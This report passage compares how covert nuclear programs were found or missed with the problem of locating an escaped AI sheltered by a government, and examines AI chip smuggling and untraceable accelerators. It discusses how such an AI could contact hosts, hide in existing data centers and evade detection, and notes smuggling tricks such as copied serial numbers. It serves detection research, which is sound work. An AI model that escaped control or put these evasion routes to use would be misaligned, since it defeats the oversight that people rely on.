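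Crail explains that Syria's known nuclear work did not fill the gap. Syria had experimented with extracting uranium from phosphates, but even natural uranium has to be made into fuel rods in a factory, and Syria's known fuel-making projects had not got beyond laboratory scale. Syria had also done some work on hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians can handle highly radioactive material. Most of this research was part of IAEA cooperation projects, and none of it was on a significant scale.

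The officials rated each judgment separately, so their certainty about the reactor did not make the weapons claim look stronger than it was. The White House was less careful in its statement that day. It said the government had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but did not mention the low confidence in a weapons program. Someone who read only the statement could not have known how thin the evidence for a weapons program was.

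### What came to light in 2025 and 2026

For years after the strike, inspectors could add little to the American account. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found that Syria had breached its obligations. Syria gave only limited access and never fully answered the agency's questions.

In 2024, shortly before Assad fell, inspectors were able to take samples at three other locations suspected of links to the reactor. The Jerusalem Post reports that samples from one location contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. According to Arms Control Today (2025), some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. That is an early step in making fuel, so the samples were a first clue to the missing fuel source.

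The larger discovery came from Syria's new government, which wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a site that Syria had never declared. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, went there during a visit on 17 and 18 August, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Officials initially spoke of several tons of material, but inspectors eventually verified about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tons was in the form of fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

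At Al Kibar itself, excavation uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called consistent with a nuclear reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 1 September, which also covers the three locations from 2024. Syria had used one for converting uranium or making fuel. It had stored construction material at the other two and planned reprocessing at one of those. Murphy (2026) adds that, according to the IAEA, Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself.

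News agencies differ on how firmly the report identifies the reactor. Murphy says the report confirms the earlier finding, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* says it repeats the words "very likely". Grossi was less guarded in public. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes him as saying that the reactor "was almost completed". On 9 September the IAEA's board ended its 2011 finding against Syria.

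Syria had therefore made fuel and at least planned for reprocessing, the two steps for which US officials presented no evidence in 2008. The officials may have known more than they disclosed. When a reporter asked where the uranium would have come from, one said there was nothing he could share. But their low confidence suggests that the agencies had not found the fuel plant. Their failure to find it was only weak evidence that it did not exist.

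The new findings make a weapons program more plausible without proving it. Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for producing material that could go directly into weapons. But ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* also quotes him saying "intentions cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, says in Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* that there is no evidence of any weapons program in Syria. He suggests the plutonium may have been for North Korea, possibly for sale to a third party.

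This is close to the explanation that Hayden's analysts considered and rejected. The fuel rods do not show whether the plutonium was meant for Syria or North Korea, because the reactor needed fuel either way. Planned reprocessing in Syria fits Syrian use slightly better, but Syria might also have preferred to send North Korea separated plutonium rather than highly radioactive used fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, says the full scope of the project and of North Korea's cooperation is still unknown. Grossi said in September that he had no instruction at the time to investigate the North Korean connection further.

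In August 2026 Axios's *Scoop* (2026) described a secret US-brokered agreement on the nuclear storage site and said that Israel had been watching the site closely. The Jewish Chronicle's *US brokers deal for atomic agency to remove ‘dirty bomb’ material* calls it Site 99 and repeats Axios's report that officials in the new Syrian government did not know about it until the Americans raised it. Ynetnews' *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* says that Israel bombed the entrances in late 2024 to keep people out, and that this may be the same site Syria declared in July.

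A US official had told Axios that the material there included yellowcake, a uranium powder from an early stage of processing. The inspectors found uranium metal, mostly in finished fuel rods. If the two sites are the same, the official's description was incomplete or wrong, even though the United States and Israel knew where the site was and had been discussing what to do about it.

The Americans had hoped to remove the uranium from Syria by the end of 2026, but on 18 August Syria's foreign minister said it would stay in the country under IAEA supervision. Ben Ari (2026), in *Syria admits holding nuclear material, refuses handover*, describes this as a reversal of the earlier plan. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog supervises 73 tons of natural uranium in Syria* reports that the uranium was still there under IAEA supervision in mid-September, and there appear to have been no later reports of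 its removal.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of the Al Kibar case is probably the order in which the evidence emerged. Evidence of contacts between people came first, satellite images then gave a location, and evidence from inside the building finally established what it was. By analogy, this suggests looking for a sheltered AI by watching a government's dealings with suppliers, engineers and intermediaries before searching its territory for buildings.

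The contacts would be harder to interpret, though. Few people know how to build a plutonium reactor, and agencies could recognize some of them by name. When the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant turned up in Syria, there were few innocent explanations. Engineers who build data centers work for thousands of ordinary customers, so a meeting between one of them and a government minister would usually mean nothing. An escaped AI system would not have to travel, and could first contact a host government by email.

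Agencies might also have less time to notice a sheltered AI system. Syria spent about six years building its reactor, which gave them several chances to detect it. A government that already had a data center could take in an AI system within days, without any new construction for a satellite to photograph.

Photographs from inside a suspected AI site would be less useful than those from inside Al Kibar, which were decisive because a reactor vessel has a distinctive design and hardly any other use. A photograph of server racks would prove that the building was a data center, but not which system was running there or who directed it.

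The comparable question at Al Kibar was what the plutonium was for. US officials had only low confidence in their answer in 2008, and experts still disagree even though inspectors have since dug up the reactor and weighed the fuel.

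## Other covert weapons programs that were missed, found or imagined

Agencies eventually identified Al Kibar, but their record with other secret nuclear programs is mixed. They overlooked Iraq's main route to a bomb until 1991, found Libya's program by watching its supplier, and in 2002 mistook an order of rocket parts for evidence that Iraq had revived its program. One suspected site in Syria remains unexplained. Agencies have often been right that a country wanted nuclear weapons but wrong about how or where it was working on them.

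### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq began work on electromagnetic isotope separation in 1982 and was installing production machines by January 1990, and no foreign agency recognized what it was doing. The method uses a strong magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, curve more sharply than the heavier ones and land in a separate collector. The United States used this method in the Second World War and then moved to more efficient ones, so experts no longer considered it a likely route to a bomb.

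*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, puts the whole nuclear effort at an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, with equipment and personnel worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Both men served on the United Nations inspection teams that uncovered the program after the Gulf War.

Foreign agencies could have noticed the purchases, but export controls did not cover the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics, which any research laboratory could buy. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have raised suspicion. Iraq also disguised the most unusual parts. Its state electricity company ordered huge iron magnet cores in rough form from a European foundry, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another enrichment method partly because buying the supplies for it would have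 attracted attention.

A satellite could also have seen the main factory at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to power a data center of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underground cables carried the electricity to the main building, and more than a hundred transformers stood beside it. The site had neither air defenses nor multiple fences, because the army had closed off the surrounding area. During the war, analysts saw the site but misidentified it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

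IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research center where Iraq was building its prototypes, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA later described this as a mistake of the whole international community, which had not designed inspections to catch a state that was trying to deceive inspectors. The discovery of Iraq's program led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information.

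The United States did not know about much of Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. *Early Western Assessments*, a web page from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the target list of 16 January 1991 contained two nuclear sites, while inspectors later uncovered more than twenty, sixteen of them "main facilities". The page gives no source for these counts, but *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, an official US audit by the GAO, reports a similar gap, with less than 15 percent of nuclear-related facilities targeted. Sometimes the agencies knew of a building but misidentified its purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), a Pentagon spokesman told reporters that aircraft had spared the Furat centrifuge site because planners thought it was a general industrial facility.

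FAS reports that the agencies nevertheless presumed Iraq wanted a nuclear explosive, had seen signs of front companies, and knew about its efforts to buy centrifuge technology. They concentrated on centrifuges, which Iraq was pursuing, and overlooked the program that was further along.

Tarmiya, a site in Iraq, was discovered partly by accident. A US aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it without knowing what it was for. In May 1991, the first inspectors to visit ruled out centrifuges and missiles. While the inspectors were in Iraq, a defector fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.

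The remaining proof was on trucks. Observers had seen the Iraqis repeatedly burying, uncovering and moving large round objects. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment programs soon afterward.

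How close Iraq was to a bomb is less certain. Tarmiya's main hall was designed for 70 separators but had only eight running, and Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent. Western analysts had thought a bomb unlikely before 1995 without significant foreign help, while Davis and Kay's article puts Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Although the analysts missed Iraq's enrichment method, their date may therefore have been wrong by only two or three years.

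At least one outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation, three years before Iraqi officials said the work began (Gsponer 2001, *Iraq's calutrons*). He did not write a report on his conclusion until 1995, four years after inspectors had exposed the program, so the claim is hard to assess.

### North Korea's centrifuge hall

In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a group of American visitors a centrifuge plant that outside analysts had not known about. One visitor was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes two clean, modern halls that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. He could not confirm that the centrifuges were running.

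Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it still contained equipment for making reactor fuel. His hosts said construction of the new plant started in April 2009, around the time North Korea expelled foreign monitors, and finished a few days before his visit. The building was visible to satellites throughout. By the time of his report, satellite images showed its new blue roof, but that gave little indication of uranium enrichment inside.

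Analysts had long suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, and the country had announced in September 2009 that its experiments were succeeding, but most analysts underestimated the scale. Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* quotes Hecker as having expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges. He wrote that the plant's capacity far exceeded his own estimate and those of most other analysts.

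North Korea may never have meant to keep this plant secret for long. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that the government put it at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, in preparation for showing it off, and cites a new three-story guest house nearby as evidence. If so, the case tells us more about how quickly a government can equip an existing building than about how long it can hide one. Hecker worried most about a second plant elsewhere, which he thought would be difficult to detect if this one had gone unnoticed at such a closely watched complex.

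### Libya and Iran

American and British agencies found Libya's centrifuge program mainly by watching its supplier. Libya began buying centrifuges and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network in 1997 and later ordered thousands more. The agencies had sources inside the network, and by 2000 British analysts thought Libya was one of its customers. In October 2003 the agencies arranged for the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed several containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia.

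The agencies already knew enough to pick out the ship, although the seizure is often described as the event that exposed the program. Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and publicly gave up its weapons programs that December. The seizure probably strengthened the case against Libya during those talks. The seizure was also incomplete, since Libya later reported that another container of parts from the same ship had reached it in March 2004.

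The Libyan discovery also provided evidence about other countries. Hecker notes that the material recovered there reputedly included North Korean uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. North Korea denied at the time that it had ever made any. A supply network has several customers, so exposing one can help agencies find the rest.

An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, made Iran's enrichment site at Natanz public at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, but called it a fuel-production site. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and suggested that it was a centrifuge plant, and IAEA officials who visited in February 2003 saw centrifuges already installed. Iran had started its centrifuge research in 1985, 17 years before the press conference, though the site was only about two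 years old.

It is unclear who first detected Natanz. The opposition group credited its own contacts inside Iran, while some press accounts say Israel gave the group the information. US agencies reportedly knew about the site before the group announced it. The announcement therefore marks when the public learned of Natanz, but someone else may have detected it earlier.

The second Iranian site, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed its location. US officials said that they had followed the project for years and that Iran had disclosed the plant because it knew the site was no longer secret. They argued that a plant with about 3,000 centrifuges was too small to fuel power reactors but large enough to make material for a bomb. They did not explain how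 they had found the site or learned its purpose.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and Jordan intercepted a shipment. The CIA concluded that they were rotors, the fast-spinning inner cylinders of centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were narrower and thicker-walled than a good rotor and closely matched the body of an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

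The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, adopted the centrifuge explanation, though the Energy and State Departments' intelligence offices dissented. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched Iraq for the suspected program and concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets.

The suspicion had some basis. Davis and Kay list 300 tons of aluminum tubing among the goods Iraq imported for its earlier centrifuge program, enough for about 2,500 outer casings. Iraq had lied about those purchases. But UN sanctions banned it from importing this grade of tube, so it had reason to be secretive whether it wanted centrifuges or rockets. The secrecy therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one.

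The tubes' dimensions were much better evidence, and they favored rockets. In 1991 inspectors had found machines with fittings made specifically for centrifuge parts, and reported that these removed most doubt about the purpose. The tubes had no such feature. A centrifuge plant would also have needed a supply of uranium gas. In conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA reported no indication that Iraq's past program had taken production of the gas beyond laboratory level.

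Underestimating Iraq in 1991 probably contributed to the false alarm of 2002. Analysts had good reason to fear repeating the mistake, and may have accepted weaker evidence as a result.

### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 US agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. Satellites had shown a large excavation, and a 1994 agreement had frozen North Korea's known plutonium work, so a hidden replacement seemed plausible. After long negotiations, North Korea agreed to a visit, and the United States provided food aid.

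The American team that visited the site in May 1999 found a large, unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex. The emptiness proved little, because North Korea had had months to remove equipment. The tunnels' size and layout were better evidence, because they would have been harder to change. The team measured the tunnels and judged them unsuitable for the kind of reactor North Korea knew how to build, and not well suited to reprocessing either. A second visit in 2000 found no significant change, and the tunnels' purpose never became clear.

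### Qusayr

The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in January 2015 that Syria might have a secret underground nuclear facility near Qusayr, by the Lebanese border. Citing intelligence, it said the site could contain a reactor or an enrichment plant, and that Syria was storing 8,000 fuel rods there. Other reports had identified the site as a weapons store for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, or as a base for Scud missiles.

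Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, compared the magazine's claims with commercial satellite images. They confirmed a guard house, five other buildings and a power line. Three of the buildings stood directly against the hillside, which was consistent with hidden tunnel entrances. Somebody had also spread plenty of excavated white limestone along the valley and covered it with brown earth. A probable drilling rig stood where the magazine had placed a well, but the images showed no connection to the nearby lake. The images could not show whether the site held fuel rods.

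None of the confirmed details is specific to a nuclear site, since an army hiding missiles would also dig tunnels, disguise the rubble and connect the site to the grid. Albright and colleagues suggested that a reactor could draw its cooling water from the ground and return it there, so that nothing would be visible from above, and they cited a small US Army reactor in Alaska as a precedent. A reactor is therefore possible, but the lack of visible cooling is not evidence that one exists, just as the missing stack at Al Kibar was not evidence that the site had no reactor.

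The site had also survived years of civil war apparently untouched. Israel had bombed Al Kibar, but Albright and colleagues point out that the survival of this site is evidence against a nuclear purpose only if Western agencies know what is inside. They concluded that its purpose was unknown and that the IAEA should visit.

Albright and colleagues' reasoning about the fuel itself was better supported. They argued that a nearly finished reactor must have had a fuel supply, possibly tens of tons of uranium, and in 2026 inspectors verified about 73 tons in Syria. That finding made it more likely that Der Spiegel's sources knew about real fuel rods, but it did not establish that any of the rods had been at Qusayr.

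### Comparing the cases

Times in the table run from the start of the particular site or purchases, unless otherwise noted. For the two imagined programs, the time is how long it took to correct the error.

| Case | Outcome | First sign | Time to detection or correction | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | Missed | Workers emptying a bombed building | 9 years | A defector and inspectors |
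| North Korea, Yongbyon hall | Missed | Official statements about enrichment | 1.5 years | North Korea's own tour |
| Libya, centrifuges | Found | Dealings of the Khan network | About 3 years | Sources inside the network |
| Iran, Natanz | Found | Not established | About 2 years; 17 for the program | An exile group, then inspectors |
| Iran, Fordow | Found | Not disclosed | At most about 3 years | Not disclosed |
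| Syria, Al Kibar | Found | Contacts with North Korean officials | About 6 years | Photographs from inside |
| Iraq, aluminum tubes | Imagined | An attempted purchase | About 3 years | Investigators after the invasion |
| North Korea, Kumchang-ri | Imagined | A large excavation | About a year | A visit to the tunnels |
| Syria, Qusayr | Unsettled | A press report citing intelligence | Unknown | None |

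In cases where the decisive source is known, it was usually someone with access to the site, as at Al Kibar, and never satellite images. Images of digging prompted much of the suspicion about Kumchang-ri and Qusayr, and more images of the same kind could not confirm or dispel it.

The detection times are less comparable than they look because they depend on when the count begins. Natanz was detected quickly if measured from the start of its construction, but very slowly if measured from the research behind it. An agency looking for a sheltered AI in an existing data center would also have difficulty deciding when the count should begin.

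### How far the cases transfer to computing

Centrifuge programs depend on a few specialized goods, such as high-strength steel for the rotors, and agencies can watch the companies that sell them. Hecker thought such supplies were the only thing that might limit North Korea's ability to build more plants. AI accelerators are specialized too, and only a few companies design the best ones, but those companies sell them by the million to ordinary customers. A government could also buy them from smugglers who already supply civilian firms. In this respect the nearest precedent is probably Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program, which everyone missed and which relied on goods with many ordinary uses.

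Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that are hard to remove. In Syria, inspectors found processed uranium particles about 17 years after the airstrike. Computing leaves no similar residue, so sampling a server rack won't show which model it ran once the host has wiped or removed the storage drives.

This would also make false alarms harder to correct. The team at Kumchang-ri could say that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor, but a hall of accelerators suits almost any AI work. Visitors might find an ordinary cloud business and still not know whether it had shared the machines with an uncontrolled AI a week earlier.

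Its electricity use could make an AI site easier to find than a centrifuge plant. By Hecker's estimates, the two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon covered 1,200 to 1,500 square meters. At the density assumed earlier, that space would hold 6,000 to 7,500 H100-equivalents, which would draw 6 to 7.5 megawatts before cooling. The centrifuges probably needed well under one megawatt. Even so, a data center of that size would be near or below the smallest that satellite images can reliably identify.

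All of these comparisons use cases that eventually became known. Iraq's program was exposed after the country lost a war, North Korea gave a tour of its plant, and South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before confirming in 1993 that they had existed. A program that closed without ever being discovered would not be in the table. The table lists six real programs or sites. If six others had escaped notice, only half would have been discovered, and the table would look the same. The detection times have the same bias, because the programs that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. False alarms may also be undercounted, since agencies rarely publish suspicions that they investigated and dropped.

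## Unexplained imports of AI chips

A state that wants to run more than a few copies of an AI it is sheltering has to obtain AI chips, and most countries can only get them from abroad. The chips pass through a few companies and at least two customs offices, all of which keep records. An import is unexplained when those records show that chips entered a country, but nobody can match them to a known data center, owner or resale. Unexplained imports are common, and the best-documented ones point to smuggling for customers in China.

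### From the factory to the buyer

Very few companies can make a leading AI accelerator. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. Any count of the world's accelerators therefore starts from the production and sales records of these companies and their customers.

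Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, a significant share of its hardware reaches its users through server manufacturers or other distributors, and Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to these intermediaries. Its quarterly accounts therefore show how much it sold but not where the hardware ended up. The largest buyers are still fairly easy to follow. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and all five publish their total capital spending.

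A server assembler, such as Supermicro or Dell, installs the accelerators in machines with serial numbers, invoices the buyer and declares the shipment to customs. If the sale needs a US export license, the application also names the intended user. Customs offices in both the exporting and importing countries record the value and category of the goods, but the categories are broad. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. That category includes laptops as well as AI servers, and buyers were also rushing to buy before a new US export rule took effect.

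Nvidia may inspect servers once they are in place. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). To get past inspections they had been warned about, smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines, according to an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

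### Comparing exports, imports and data centers

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries should both record them, so an analyst can compare the two figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the earlier figure of $26,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would be worth about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

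The comparison of trade records worked because only one side had a reason to hide the trade. Exporters in Malaysia were evading US controls, but their customers in China could declare the servers honestly because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. A government sheltering an AI could leave a delivery out of its import statistics, since it runs its own customs office. The mismatch would then be reversed, with other countries recording exports that the host did not record as imports. If the sellers also lied about the destination, neither set of records would show the shipment.

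Import and export records can also differ when both countries report honestly. Importers often include freight and insurance in the value while exporters leave them out, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. The billing address on an invoice may also differ from the goods' destination. Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's sales by billing address but only 1 to 2 percent of shipments, according to Fortune (2025), because companies pay through offices there and have the goods sent elsewhere.

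To look for a hidden cluster, the analyst also has to subtract the chips in known data centers and those that have left the country. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trading partners record selling a country $260 million of AI servers, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The country's records show that it sent 4,000 of them abroad, and its known data centers hold 3,000, which leaves 3,000 unaccounted for. But if traders actually sent 7,000 abroad, all 10,000 would be accounted for. An error of that size is realistic, since Malaysia recorded sending China less than a sixth of the servers that China recorded receiving from Malaysia.

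An unrecorded re-export and a hidden data center look the same in one country's figures. Checking neighboring countries' import records can help, but only if those countries report honestly. If the chips were going to a secret host, the unexplained imports would appear in the country where the chips left the legal supply chain, which may be thousands of kilometers from where they are running.

Analysts also know the location of only a minority of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities holding about 15 percent of them, in a project that focused on large, visible sites. Comparing imports with that list would leave chips unaccounted for in most countries. An intelligence agency would need its own, much more complete list before it could treat such a gap as suspicious.

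### Chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million frontier accelerators worldwide. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, which is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

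Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would fill ten facilities of the largest size considered earlier, or a thousand of the size that holds about 60 copies of a large model. The largest hidden cluster could be smaller than this, since there are several ordinary reasons why chips have no named owner.

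Many of the 3.36 million chips belong to companies that Epoch AI does not track individually. There are dozens of smaller cloud providers, and their customers include government-backed projects in many countries. Other chips were probably smuggled. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, which would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million if, as Epoch AI assumes, they came from outside Nvidia's sales to its largest customers.

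Some chips are not running yet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. A search for working data centers would therefore miss about 4 million H100-equivalents even if nobody were hiding any.

The count itself may also be wrong. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total, which is as large as the entire quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

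The number of untraceable chips is probably larger now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own accelerators alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips do not add to the untraceable total, because Google is a known owner, but the rest of the market has also grown. If a fixed percentage of sales is untraceable, the total rises every quarter.

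Knowing who owns the chips does not rule out sheltering. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not who uses them or which country they are in. Most traced chips belong to a few American companies, and the five largest buyers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A foreign government could hardly take over these companies' main data centers in secret, but it could much more easily commandeer a local cloud company whose chips were already accounted for.

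### How much smuggling goes undetected

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling in violation of those controls is the best available test of whether large secret purchases are noticed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

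Epoch AI combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each probably sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, with wide, overlapping ranges.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range that Epoch AI gives as 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on the CNAS work and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed parts of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not fully independent, and an error in the assumptions about dealers could affect all of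 them.

The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the detected share is probably between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of about 25 percent, although a note in the same report gives the upper figure as 60 percent. Epoch AI did not measure this share, and based its estimate partly on the estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

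The detection rate also affects how much an agency can learn from finding nothing. If the agency would catch only a quarter of large secret purchases, then failing to find one should reduce the odds that it happened by just a quarter. Intelligence agencies may catch a larger share than the journalists and prosecutors whose cases Epoch AI counted, but they do not publish their results.

### The largest cases

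Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of that.

The larger one is a 2026 US indictment of several Supermicro employees, including an executive. Prosecutors allege that they directed about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI puts the total at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. According to the indictment, the front company also "did not have the capacity to store or use" its purchases. This is the same comparison between purchases and data centers, applied to one company instead of a country.

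The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly newer models, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI does not treat the alleged diversion as proven, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the chips were diverted. The C4ADS (2026) study of smuggling routes describes Megaspeed's network of owners as possibly linked to China.

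The schemes in smaller US cases lasted from a few months to nearly three years. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, a California company, shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s in that case. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty over a scheme that ran from October 2024 to May 2025. According to the plea deal, 1,776 of its chips are believed to have reached China. In Florida, prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 older A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. They used a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never took part in a real estate deal.

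These dates show how long the schemes ran but not when investigators first became suspicious. In the Supermicro case, the US Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because catching someone once can reveal years of earlier deliveries. That helps an agency reconstruct what a host bought, but the chips may already be running.

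Enforcement has also had limited resources. CNAS notes that the enforcement budget of the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls fell in real terms even after the bureau took on many new controls in 2022. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect limited enforcement effort, and a determined intelligence service could probably detect more.

### Transit countries

Smugglers favor countries with a legitimate technology trade, because a new shipment of servers there attracts little attention. Malaysia, for example, is a center of chip manufacturing and a fast-growing location for data centers. In March 2025, its trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. According to Fortune, he was concerned that servers might "suddenly move to another ship". By then, Singapore had charged three men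 with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers.

Public records can sometimes reveal very small shipments. C4ADS found 50 consignments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average consignment was worth $268,000, or roughly ten H100-equivalents. C4ADS could find them because the paperwork named the chips. Its search would have missed a shipment labeled "computer parts", and it warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

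The same study found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which had ties to the government and the defense industry. Suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. A secret national program or a government sheltering an AI could easily use suppliers like these.

The routes also reach beyond China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on smuggling to Russia. A host that no company may legally supply could use existing brokers who ask few questions instead of building its own network. Paying them would create a separate trail.

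### Checking where a chip is

Trade records only show where a chip was last sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, but a state sheltering an AI system would not let them in. The alternative is for chips to report their own location.

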